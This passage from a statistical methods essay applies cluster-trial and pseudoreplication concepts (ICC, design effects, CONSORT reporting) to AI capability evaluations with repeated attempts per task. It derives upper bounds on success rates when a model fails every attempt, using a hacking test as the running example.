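The 86% in the last row includes trials that used any recognized adjustment for clustering, even if they had too few clusters for it. Kahan and colleagues also checked whether each trial had enough clusters for its method. The median was 25 clusters, and 69% of the trials had fewer than the 40 that statisticians commonly recommend for an uncorrected mixed-effects model or GEE. None of the trials that used these methods reported a small-sample correction. Of the 99 trials that stated their number of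 clusters, 64 were at risk of too many false positives. Fourteen of these did not report allowing for clustering, and the other 50 had fewer than 40 clusters and reported no correction.

The 65% figure overstates the harm. Some trialists may have used a correction without reporting it, and a mixed-effects model with 35 clusters has a false-positive rate only slightly above 5%. An uncorrected GEE with six clusters is a much more serious error, but the audit puts both in the same category.

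### The CONSORT extension

CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist of what the report of a randomized trial should contain. It first appeared in 1996, and many medical journals now require it. A 2004 extension for cluster trials modified 15 of the 22 items. Trialists had to explain why they randomized clusters and how they chose the sample size, including the number of clusters, their size and the assumed ICC. They also had to report how the analysis accounted for clustering, how many clusters and people remained at each stage, and the ICC for each main outcome.

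Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues (2012), in *Consort 2010 statement*, revised the extension to match a new version of the main checklist. They added the possibility of unequal clusters to the sample-size item and provided a separate list for abstracts. An abstract should state how many clusters were in each arm and whether the conclusion concerns the clusters or the people in them. The title should identify the trial as cluster-randomized, partly so that a large number of participants does not mislead readers. The guidance does not cover trials with one cluster per arm.

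Ivers and colleagues compared 139 trials from 2000–2004 with 161 from the four years after the first extension. Five of 14 reporting items improved significantly. The share of trials reporting how many clusters dropped out rose from 71% to about 84%, and more trialists identified the design in the title or abstract and justified using it. But the share of trials that allowed for clustering in the analysis was 72% before the extension and 68% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 6, so a large improvement is unlikely.

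The extension was a guide to reporting, and Campbell and colleagues say that it is not a guide to good analysis. In the sample of 300 trials, 94% described their method of analysis, but only 70% used one that clearly allowed for clustering. Trialists could satisfy the reporting item on analysis by describing the wrong test. Many may also have been unaware of the extension. Of 165 high-impact journals surveyed, only 3% mentioned it in their online instructions to authors.

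The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the extension itself. The extension became available to the whole medical literature at once, so there was only one treated unit, and other influences on trialists changed during the same years. *Systematic review finds major deficiencies in sample size methodology and reporting*, which covers trials where clusters switch to the treatment one after another, also links CONSORT statements to only limited gains in reporting.

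Having a statistician on the team may improve a trial's methods more than a journal's endorsement of CONSORT does. *A systematic review of cluster randomised trials in residential facilities*, which covered trials in homes for older people, found that quality had improved over time. It found stronger evidence of a benefit from having a statistician or similar specialist among the co-authors than from journal endorsement, though this could be partly because careful researchers are more likely to recruit a statistician.

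### Why trialists publish the ICC

A trialist has to choose the number of villages before collecting any data, but the right number depends on the ICC, which can only be estimated from data. Trialists usually take the ICC from earlier trials with similar outcomes and clusters. *Methods for evaluating area-wide and organisation-based interventions in health and health care* presents ICCs for a range of health outcomes and types of organization for this purpose. According to the NIH chapter, ICCs in primary care have ranged from about 0.01 to 0.05. With 50 patients per practice, the design effect is 1.49 for an ICC of 0.01 and 3.45 for an ICC of 0.05, so the choice of ICC can more than double the size of a trial.

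One earlier trial is a poor guide to the ICC, because a trial with few clusters estimates it imprecisely. If the true ICC is 0.05 and a trialist measures 50 people in each of 20 villages, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. The trialist could easily get an estimate of 0.01 or 0.09, which would imply a design effect of 1.5 or 5.4. To narrow this range, trialists need ICC estimates from many trials, including those in which the ICC had little effect on the conclusion.

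Researchers were slow to report intracluster correlation coefficients (ICCs). Only one of the 51 African trials reported an ICC, according to the 2004 *CONSORT statement* for cluster trials. Ivers and colleagues found one in 18% of their 300 trials, with no sign of improvement after the 2004 statement. In a review of 106 trials in children from 2004 to 2010, cited by Campbell and colleagues, the share was 37%.

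Some designs make the ICC hard to report. Trialists often match clusters in pairs and randomize one of each pair to prevent the arms from differing by chance. The difference within a pair then combines the treatment effect with the ordinary variation between clusters, which are hard to separate. The NIH chapter suggests grouping clusters in fours, with two assigned to each arm, so that analysts can compare clusters under the same treatment to see how much they vary.

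### Editors and rejection letters

Ecologists tried to solve the problem mainly through teaching and refereeing. According to Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, Hurlbert recommended clearer textbooks with non-technical examples of good design, and editors who knew more statistics and were stricter about flawed manuscripts. Heffner and colleagues then checked whether practice had changed, using seven journals that Hurlbert had surveyed. Among 892 articles, nearly all from 1992, they found 119 with manipulative field experiments and inferential statistics. Of these, 14 (12%) contained pseudoreplication, compared with 48% in Hurlbert's survey.

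The true improvement was probably smaller. Heffner and colleagues first judged that 29% of the papers contained the error, then lowered the figure to 12% after writing to the researchers for explanations. If Hurlbert judged from the published papers alone, as he seems to have done, 29% is the fairer figure to compare with his, though the fall is still substantial. More than half of the apparent errors in the later papers were problems of reporting or classification. Some papers had omitted the degrees of freedom or described the design unclearly, and others had studied differences that the researchers had not created. A CONSORT-style list of units, samples and degrees of freedom might have prevented many of these problems.

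Later audits of particular subjects found much higher rates. Davies and Gray cite a review by Waller and colleagues, which found that 39% of studies of primate communication were pseudoreplicated. Waller's group considered the problem avoidable in 88% of the pseudoreplicated studies, or about a third of all the studies. Ramage and colleagues found pseudoreplication in 68% of studies of how logging affects biodiversity in tropical rainforests. Logged forests are expensive to replicate, so the 68% figure fits the pattern Hurlbert saw across different kinds of fieldwork. Because the audits covered different subjects and used different judges, these percentages do not show that pseudoreplication became more common in ecology as a whole after 1992.

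Strict refereeing can lead researchers to correct their analysis when the data contain enough independent units. In 1997 the *British Medical Journal* sent Bland a paper about a team of specialists who visited residential homes. The researchers had randomized homes but analysed residents individually. Bland recommended comparing the homes' averages or using a multilevel model, and the journal rejected the paper. The study later appeared in *The Lancet* with a well-known medical statistician as an additional author and an analysis that used generalized estimating equations (GEE) to account for the grouping of residents within homes.

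The ecologist with a single burnt hillside has no such remedy. The ecologist should honestly state the limits of the comparison, but Davies and Gray warn that doing so can give reviewers "ammunition" for rejecting the paper. If editors reject papers for disclosing their limits, researchers have a reason to be vague. A reporting checklist avoids this problem if editors use it to obtain the missing information and let readers judge what the evidence supports.

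### Questions for a capability report

Many CONSORT items apply to a capability test with little change if tasks replace clusters and attempts replace people. They apply even if the tasks aren't randomized, because they concern the number of units and how much those units varied.

| Information required in a cluster trial | Question for a capability report |
| --- | --- |
| Cluster design stated in the title or abstract | Does the summary give the number of tasks as well as the number of attempts? |
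| Reason for using clusters | Why did the testers repeat tasks instead of adding new ones? |
| Eligibility of clusters | How did they choose the tasks, and from what range of possible tasks? |
| Basis of the sample size | How did they decide on the numbers of tasks and attempts, and what ICC did they assume? |
| Flow of clusters and participants | How many tasks and attempts did they start, exclude or lose to technical faults? |
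| Blinding of those who assess outcomes | Did the graders know which model or condition they were grading? |
| Method of analysis | How does the confidence interval or upper bound allow for attempts that share a task? |
| ICC for each main outcome | How alike were attempts on the same task? |
| Generalizability | Does the conclusion concern these tasks or a wider class? |

Answers to these questions would let a reader correct a faulty analysis, though they would not strengthen a weak test. A reader who knows the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the ICC can recalculate the standard error even if the testers treated every attempt as independent.

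*Science Prediction Universe* reports two standard deviations for Astra Max, 0.150 within tasks and 0.219 among the tasks' average scores, and these are enough to estimate an ICC. Because each average includes only five runs, a small part of the variation among the averages comes from differences between runs of the same task. Subtracting this part leaves a variance between tasks of 0.219² − 0.150²/5, or about 0.043, which gives an ICC of about 0.66. The 145 runs therefore provide about as much information about average performance on tasks of this kind as 40 independent runs would, and more runs on the same tasks could not raise that number above 44.

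When every attempt fails, the testers would have to borrow an ICC from other models or easier tasks, as trialists do when planning a trial, and explain why it should apply to their own test. They could do this only if other testers had published their ICCs or the number of successes on each task.

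## Repeated model samples as measurements on one task

A tester who wants to use an ICC estimated from other models must first decide which observations form a cluster. This is usually easy in cluster-randomized trials, because people already live in villages or attend clinics. It is harder with an AI model, whose attempts may resemble one another because they share a task, a family of similar tasks, the prompts and tools that the tester supplied, or several of these at once.

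### From capability to attempt

The table matches the levels of a capability test with those of a field experiment and a cluster trial, using a test of hacking ability as the example.

| Level | In a hacking test | In ecology | In a cluster trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Breaking into computer networks | All lakes of a certain class | All villages that might use the treatment |
| Task family | Attacks on one type of web server | One lake | A district |
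| Task | One particular server | One spot on the lake bed | A village |
| Test setup | Prompt, tools, time limit and sandbox | The water system that aquaria share | The staff who treat and measure people |
| Attempt | One run against that server | One leaf bag | One villager |

The setup includes a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment where the model can act without affecting real systems. It also includes a scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. Testers often use the same setup for every task, so it isn't a level between task and attempt the way a village is a level between district and villager.

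The experimental unit depends on the claim. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new prompt helps the model against one server, and randomly gives each of 200 attempts the old prompt or the new one. Each attempt is then an experimental unit because it receives its own treatment, like the bags of oak and maple leaves scattered within a single plot. If the tester claims that the new prompt helps against web servers in general, the servers are the units.

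Reports sometimes count responses in one figure and prompts in another. Kaur describes a model card, a developer's published account of a model, for which testers sampled five responses to each prompt. They scored 1,640 responses but reported the number of prompts that had gone wrong. Users receive responses, so a claim about real use needs the rate per response, which readers cannot work out from those figures.

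### The ecological forms in a model test

Testing models with many attempts on one task is equivalent to simple pseudoreplication. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking overall, but their success rates on any particular server differ, typically by 20 percentage points in either direction. If testers compare them on one server where both succeed about half the time, they will find a statistically significant difference in about 14% of comparisons with 10 attempts per model, and in about 83% with 1,000. As in Hurlbert's beetle field, the difference on that server is usually real, but it does not show that one model is the better hacker overall.

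In temporal pseudoreplication, the tester runs the same suite on several days and counts the daily scores as replicates. Their spread shows how much chance and changes in the service affect the score, but every score comes from the same tasks. Successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) are also poor replicates, because each retains most of what the previous one had learned.

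Reruns help predict what score someone else would get on the same benchmark. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) aimed to do this in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*. They gave several models 100 simple questions about compass directions, repeated the test up to 30 times, and based their intervals on the spread of the run averages. One model, run on a local computer with a fixed random seed, gave the same answers every time, so its interval had zero width. That interval is correct for reruns, but it does not measure how the model would do on 100 other questions about directions.

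Blackwell and colleagues also used reruns to compare two services offering the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average score was 0.833 through Microsoft's service and 0.840 through OpenAI's, a gap of less than one question in 100, but with 90 reruns it was statistically significant (P = .013). They tested one service and then the other, so anything else that changed in between could have produced the gap. Alternating between the services would have dealt with this, just as alternating the treatments along the bench would have dealt with a similar problem in Hurlbert's aquaria.

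Testers commit implicit pseudoreplication when they draw error bars from attempts alone. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. One formula they recommend for the standard error divides by the total number of attempts, while another separates variation between tasks from variation within them. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search succeeded in 6.6% of attempts, with an ICC of 0.304. The first formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for these 1,664 attempts. But the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.304, or about 20, so the attempts are worth about 83 independent ones, and the standard error for a claim about questions of this kind is about 2.7 points.

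Sacrificial pseudoreplication arises when testers pool attempts from several tasks, especially if some tasks have many more attempts than others, as cheap tasks easily can. Suppose a model succeeds in 180 of 200 attempts on a cheap task and, with ten attempts on each of four expensive tasks, succeeds 2, 1, 0 and 3 times. Pooling gives a success rate of 77.5% with a standard error of 2.7 points. The average of the five task rates is 30%, with a standard error of 16 points.

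Using the average cluster size in the design effect formula works only if clusters are mildly unequal. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reasonable for unequal clusters, without that limit. In the example, the average is 48 attempts per task, and with an ICC of 0.5 the formula gives an effective sample size of about 10. An exact calculation gives about 3, because the pooled rate depends mostly on one task.

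Attempts that share a scaffold or sandbox, like aquaria that share a water system, can all be affected by the same fault. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each attempt after 120 seconds and scored timeouts as failures. If a question usually takes the agent three minutes, nearly all 64 attempts will fail, and running more won't show whether the model or the time limit was responsible. When two models use the same setup, a fault in it tends to lower both scores, which partly protects the comparison between them but not a claim that either model is unable to do the task.

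Finally, a tester may use one task, or one family of tasks, to represent a whole capability, as Kroodsma's imaginary experiment used one recording to represent a whole dialect. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training on five simulated business settings, each with about 100 tasks. The average success rate rose by 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support, with standard errors of about one point. Gains in the other three settings ranged from 8.6 to 9.3 points. A tester who had used only the banking tasks would have had a precise estimate, but one well above the gains in the other four settings.

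The five gains average 9.0 points. For a claim about these five settings, the standard error can be based on the variation among tasks within each setting, which makes it about 0.5 points. For a claim about business settings in general, the five settings are the sample, and the standard error is about 1.7 points. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval then runs from about 4 to 14 points.

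### Independent given the prompt

A good objection to comparing attempts with leaf bags is that bags at one spot lie in the same water and may affect one another, whereas separately sampled outputs are independent given the prompt. Testers might reasonably ask why statisticians want to treat the outputs as correlated.

The objection is correct for a claim about one server. But someone who wants to learn about other servers does not know beforehand whether this one is unusually easy or hard for the model, and every attempt on it shares that difficulty.

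In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, three quarters of the tasks in a population are hard and the rest are easy. The model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task and an 80% chance on an easy one, so its overall success rate is 35%. If a tester draws a task without knowing its kind and the first attempt succeeds, the probability that the task is easy rises from 25% to 57%, and the chance that a second attempt will succeed rises from 35% to 54%. If the tester already knew the kind of task, the first result would not change the chance of a second success.

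In general, if μ is the average success rate and ρ the ICC, the chance of success on a second attempt after a first success is

μ + ρ(1 − μ).

The ICC in the example is about 0.30, which gives 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.65, or 0.54 again. Milletarì and Kundu show that two attempts on a randomly drawn task have a covariance equal to the between-task variance in success rates, although the attempts are independent once the task is fixed. Both statements also hold for fish in a randomly chosen pond, which is why Hurlbert and his critics could disagree about whether such fish are independent.

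Whether outputs are independent given the prompt also depends on how the tester collects them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for probability estimates either one per call or five in a single answer. Jhang does not count the five as independent samples, because the model could see the earlier estimates while producing the later ones.

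Even separate calls may share influences on the server. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero. At this setting the model should always choose the most probable next word, but the runs produced 80 different outputs. The outputs became identical only when the lab used software whose calculations did not depend on how the server grouped requests. If grouping can change an output, attempts in the same batch may share an influence besides the prompt. The effect is probably small compared with that of task difficulty, but few testers could detect it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the study of coding tests, looked for differences between runs but could not rule out an influence that stayed constant across them, because the providers did not disclose the order in which they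 processed requests.

### Miller's rule

Much of the current advice on repeated attempts draws on Miller's 2024 guide. Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each of them K times. Miller averages the K answers to each question and calculates the standard error from the n averages, much as a trialist compares cluster averages. Let V be the variance of the success rates between questions, and W the average variance of a single answer to a given question. The variance of the overall score is then

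(V + W/K)/n.

More answers per question reduce only the second term, just as extra people in the same villages do. In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, which is 1 − ρ, since the ICC in this example is 1/3. Miller advises raising K until W/K is small compared with V.

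Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. If the questions in the example are true-or-false, a model at temperature zero always gives whichever answer it previously gave more often. W falls to zero, but every success rate becomes 0 or 1, so V triples to 1/4. The score is exactly as uncertain as it was with one answer per question at the original temperature, and repeating the questions no longer reduces that uncertainty.

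The guide separately covers grouped questions, such as several about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test, accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The software paper *evalci* (2026) attributes this threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller measured it for grouped questions. With repeated answers, the size of the increase depends on the number of attempts as well as the ICC. At an ICC of 0.74, pooling five attempts per task makes the standard error half as large as it should be, and pooling twelve makes it a third as large.

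### How alike attempts are

In *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, Gallo, Goh and colleagues reanalysed a study from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, in which researchers had repeatedly prompted a model about medical abstracts. Gallo and colleagues found that pooling the responses without accounting for their correlation had led to misleading claims of statistical significance and misleading conclusions.

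Several studies have since measured the correlation on other kinds of task. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two kinds of prompt. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times. Mustahsan and colleagues tested models on GAIA and also on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining information from several documents. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* covers 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each problem and prompt.

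The last column of the table is 1/ρ, the ceiling on the effective sample size for a single task.

| Study | Type of task | Attempts per task | ICC | Ceiling for one task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues | Mathematics | 3 | 0.48–0.86 | 1.2–2.1 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA | mostly 64 | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–3.3 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | FRAMES | mostly 64 | 0.50–0.71 | 1.4–2.0 |
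| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Classification | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–2.0 |
| *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* | Programming | 5 | 0.59–0.95 | 1.1–1.7 |

These ICCs are far higher than those in most cluster trials, because two attempts by one model at one task differ only by chance, whereas people in the same village differ in many ways unrelated to their village. Even unlimited attempts on one task provide only as much evidence about average performance on other tasks as one to about three single attempts, each on a different task. In the classification study, ten ratings of an item were worth at most 1.81 independent ratings, and another ten would raise that figure only to 1.89.

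Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues report that the standard error of the score fell from 0.0288 with one run to 0.0285 with two and 0.0273 with three, a total reduction of about 5%. Three independent runs would have reduced it by 42%, so these figures contradict the paper's description of the decline as roughly following the square root of the number of runs. With the paper's average ICC of 0.68, the formula predicts a fall of about 11% for a claim about similar problems, so the reported 5% is small even after allowing for correlation between runs.

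They found a larger benefit for rankings. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the three runs combined, and they report that using two runs removed about 83% of these inversions. That is a good reason to run a leaderboard test twice, but the 83% figure overstates the ranking's reliability because the three-run standard includes the runs being checked. All the runs also used the same 105 problems, so even a stable order might change with a new set.

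In the programming study, the correct width of an interval depends on whether the claim is about new problems of the same kind or only the 99 problems tested. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% of the problems, pooling all attempts gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide for new problems and only 4.1 for the fixed set. The pooled interval is too wide for the fixed set because pooling counts lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. With the right intervals for new problems, the study could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

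More runs would have helped little. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation to average out. Unlimited runs could narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 and caution that results might vary more between runs at the higher temperatures common in other tests.

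A tester who can get new tasks for free should therefore run each one once. With a budget of 400 attempts and five times as much variance between tasks as within them, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. But good tasks are expensive to write and check. On the programming problems, a second attempt is worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five attempts are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Testers also need at least two attempts per task to estimate the ICC, and the researchers recommend a pilot with two or three attempts per task.

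The correlation can be just as high among tasks of one family. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, has an average of about 45 questions per underlying rule. Across 30 models, the ICC for questions from one rule ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, so several thousand questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this correlation widens the interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that the benchmark cannot distinguish three leading models whose scores are within a point of one another. This may be too pessimistic, because the models answered the same questions. Miller recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question, so that difficulty common to both cancels out.

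A high ICC is not good or bad in itself. Mustahsan and colleagues read it as a sign of reliability and say that testers should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, but that rule can fail. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while its successor solves every task 80% of the time. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, but the ICC drops from 1 to 0.

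The ICC may also depend on how hard the tasks are for the model, so an estimate from easier tasks may not apply to harder ones. GPT-4o seldom succeeded on the hardest GAIA questions, and its ICC there was 0.30, compared with 0.56 to 0.66 on the two easier levels.

### What hierarchical models add

Miller's method works well when there are many tasks with the same number of attempts each, but it is less suitable for small suites. According to *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Bowyer and colleagues showed in 2025 that the usual intervals based on a normal distribution fail on small benchmarks. A tester may also need to analyse several levels at once, with different numbers of tasks per family and attempts per task.

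HiBayES, a framework that Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025, analyzes such data with hierarchical Bayesian models, which are closely related to the mixed-effects models that trialists use. An analyst might model the log-odds of success as an overall level plus separate amounts for the task family, the task and the test setup. The analyst also specifies a prior, a probability distribution describing which values seem plausible before the test. The software combines the prior with the results and returns a range of plausible values for every level.

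In a simple version, the analyst assumes that the success rates of different tasks follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes this distribution by its average, ξ, and a number δ, also between 0 and 1, that measures how much tasks differ. The variance between tasks is ξ(1 − ξ)δ and the average variance within them is ξ(1 − ξ)(1 − δ), so δ is the ICC. The analyst estimates ξ and δ from a pilot and uses them to decide how many more runs to give each task.

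The model also makes estimates from few attempts less extreme. Suppose the average success rate is 0.3 and the ICC is 0.2. A task with two successes in two attempts has an observed rate of 100%, but the model estimates it at about 53%, because a system could easily succeed twice by luck on a harder task. With 100 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate is 97%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to compare two systems on three sets of questions, one of them small. It finds that prior information reduces the extra variability from the small set.

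If the data cover only one family, any estimate of how much families differ comes from the prior. The same is true of the variation between tasks when the model fails every attempt. The analyst can still calculate an upper bound on the success rate, but it may depend heavily on the ICC that the prior assumes, so a careful report would show the bound under several ICC values.

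## What failed attempts show when they are grouped by task

If a model fails 10 tasks 100 times each, the upper limit on its average success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 26%, depending on how alike attempts at the same task are. To find a limit between those two values, a tester has to calculate how often all 1,000 attempts would fail when attempts share tasks.

### The chance of no success

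Assume for now that the ten tasks are random draws from all the tasks that the claim covers. Let p be the average success rate over that whole population and ρ the ICC. As before, suppose that the success rates of individual tasks follow a beta distribution. Statisticians usually describe this distribution by two positive numbers:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The first attempt at a task fails with probability β/(α + β), which equals 1 − p. If it fails, the task is more likely to be a hard one, so the second attempt is more likely to fail. After j failures, the next attempt fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). If p is 10% and ρ is 0.5, for example, the first attempt fails 90% of the time, the second fails 95% of the time after one failure, and the third fails 96.7% of the time after two. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of no success in m attempts at one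 task:

P₀ = ∏ (β + j)/(α + β + j), for j from 0 to m − 1.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use this formula to study how often repeated sampling finds at least one correct answer. They also prove that, at a given average success rate, any positive correlation between attempts makes it more likely that all of them fail than if they were independent.

Tasks are independent draws, so the probability that all ten remain unsolved is P₀¹⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which P₀¹⁰ = 0.05, which means P₀ = 0.741. There is no simple formula for p, but a computer can find it by trying values. The second column of the table gives the results.

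| ICC (ρ) | Bound with a beta distribution | Bound from the design effect | Bound for the least favourable distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 11.3% | 20.2% | 20.8% |
| near 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |

As ρ approaches 1, the model either always or never solves a given task, so p is the share of tasks it can solve. We then learn no more from a hundred attempts at a task than from one, and the bound equals the simple bound for n = 10.

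The ICCs in the measurements of repeated attempts described earlier ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. An ICC of 0.30 gives a bound of 3.2%, and an ICC of 0.95 gives 21%. Even 3.2% is more than ten times the 0.3% that a tester would get by counting all 1,000 attempts as independent.

A model that succeeds only a few per cent of the time on average may also solve some tasks easily. With ρ at 0.5 and p at the bound of 5.7%, the model succeeds less than 1% of the time on about three quarters of the tasks, but more than half of the time on about 4% of them. A random sample of ten tasks has about a 65% chance of including none of that 4%.

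The 0.3% bound is correct for a narrower claim about the model's average success rate on these ten tasks alone. This claim needs no assumption about ρ, because the test includes all the tasks it covers. For any one of the ten tasks, the bound from its 100 failures is 3%.

### Why the design effect gives a different answer

A quicker method is to divide the 1,000 attempts by the design effect and put the result into the simple formula. For ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 20.8 and the effective sample size is 48, which gives a bound of 6.0%. For ρ = 0.5, the bound is 14.0%. Both bounds are two to three times those from the beta distribution.

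The methods disagree because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, and two distributions with the same average and variance can have very different chances of producing a zero. Bay and Yearick likewise treat the design effect as exact only for estimating an average success rate.

If ρ = 0.2 and p = 2.2%, the 1,000 attempts would produce 22 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 21. Most of that variation comes from the occasional task that the model solves dozens of times. The shortcut treats the 1,000 attempts as 48 independent ones, which gives the right variance for the average success rate but a 34% chance that every attempt fails. Under the beta distribution, that chance is only 5%, because the model can solve many of the tasks, though rarely, and 100 attempts per task are often enough to produce a success on one of them.

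It is possible to say how much each attempt is worth for ruling out a success rate. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/(kW), where k is the number of tasks and W is the number of independent attempts to which the m attempts at one task are equivalent:

W = ∑ 1/[1 + jρ/(1 − ρ)], for j from 0 to m − 1.

With ρ at 0.5, the second attempt at a task counts as half an attempt, the third as a third of an attempt and the hundredth as a hundredth. Together, the 100 attempts count as 5.2, compared with 2.0 for estimating an average. With ρ at 0.2, they count as 13.5, compared with 4.8. Unlike the effective sample size for an average, W has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly.

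The beta distribution is an assumption, however, and here it is a favourable one. For a given average and ICC, a record without successes is most likely when there are only two kinds of task, those the model can never solve and those it solves at some fixed rate. That rate has to be p + ρ(1 − p), which is also the chance of a second success after a first. If each task gets enough attempts to reveal the second kind almost certainly, the bound is

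p = uρ/[1 − u(1 − ρ)],

where u is the bound for ρ = 1, or 26% for ten tasks. This gives the last column of the table. At ρ = 0.2, the bound is 6.5%, so the design-effect shortcut is much closer to the least favourable case than to the beta distribution. It falls slightly below that case, though, so a tester who wants a bound that holds for every distribution with a given ICC should use the formula with u.

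Some evidence suggests that a beta distribution describes how success rates vary across real tasks reasonably well. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* fitted one to half of its programming problems and predicted what share of the other half a model would solve at least once in three attempts. Averaged over many random splits, the predictions were off by about one percentage point. But the models tested solved between 31% and 87% of the problems, and three attempts reveal little about tasks that a model solves once in a thousand tries.

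Bay and Yearick analyse a longer record, in which a small Llama 3 model made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems. Its average success rate was 27%, with an ICC of 0.48. From these figures, the beta formula predicts that about 21% of the problems would remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 5.5% after 10,000. The model actually left only 2% unsolved after 10,000. The formula therefore somewhat overstated how persistent failure was, which is the safer direction of error for an inability claim. But the record also shows that a task can look impossible after 100 attempts even though the model can solve it.

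### Why the failures cannot reveal ρ

When some attempts succeed, the way the successes are spread across tasks gives information about ρ. Five successes on one task suggest that this task is easy for the model and the others are hard, while one success on each of five tasks suggests that the tasks are more alike in difficulty. When every attempt fails, the results don't provide this information.

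A record of 1,000 failures would occur about 61% of the time if the model succeeded in 0.05% of attempts at every task. It would be equally likely if ρ were 0.5 and the average success rate were 0.96%, or if the model could always solve 4.9% of tasks and never solve the rest. The tester cannot use the record to tell these cases apart, even though the average success rate is about a hundred times higher in the last than in the first. If the tester knew that p was 5%, a record without successes would be evidence of a high ρ, but p is what the tester is trying to find out. A success rate of zero would always produce this record, whatever the value of ρ.

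The usual estimator of the ICC compares the variation between tasks with the variation within them. Here both are zero, so the estimate is 0/0. Bay and Yearick warn that the estimator can return a small or negative number when a benchmark has many problems that a model always or never solves, and they recommend setting negative values to zero. Doing so is harmless when the tester is reporting an average score that includes some successes. But a program that also returned zero for 0/0 would produce the lowest possible bound, 0.3%, even though the data provide no support for it.

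Official statisticians have the same difficulty with surveys, and they use the raw count. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets the rules for a US agency whose surveys often sample people in clusters. If nobody in the sample has a condition, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. The agency then calculates the confidence interval from the actual number of people and flags the estimate for review by an official, who may decide not to publish it. This convention is reasonable for an agency that publishes thousands of percentages, but using it for an inability claim amounts to assuming that ρ is zero, which a reviewer could not check from the record.

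*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) avoids choosing an ICC by reporting two bounds, one for candidate solutions and one for tasks. No candidate was rejected in a group drawn from 25 tasks. If the candidates are independent, their rejection rate is at most 4.95%. If only the tasks are independent, the share of tasks with a rejection is at most 11.29%. The two bounds are fairly close because there were few candidates per task. The first bound implies about 59 candidates, or two to three per task. With 100 attempts per task, as in the capability test, the bounds are far apart.

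### Borrowing an ICC

The ICC therefore has to come from outside the test, as it does when researchers plan a trial. *A hybrid approach to comparing parallel-group and stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials* (Sarkodie, Wason and Grayling, 2022) reviewed how researchers chose the ICC for 33 British trials. They relied on an earlier study in a similar setting in 47% of the trials, chose a value they considered conservative in 29%, used a pilot study in 12%, and gave no reason in the remaining 12%. The values ranged from 0.002 to 0.5, with a median of 0.05, and none of the researchers used a confidence interval or probability distribution to represent uncertainty about the ICC.

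*Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* still describes getting a robust ICC as a challenge, and proposes a Bayesian model that uses elicited knowledge. Testers could similarly ask people who know the tasks well how much they expect the model's success rate to vary from task to task, then report the bound for the full range of answers.

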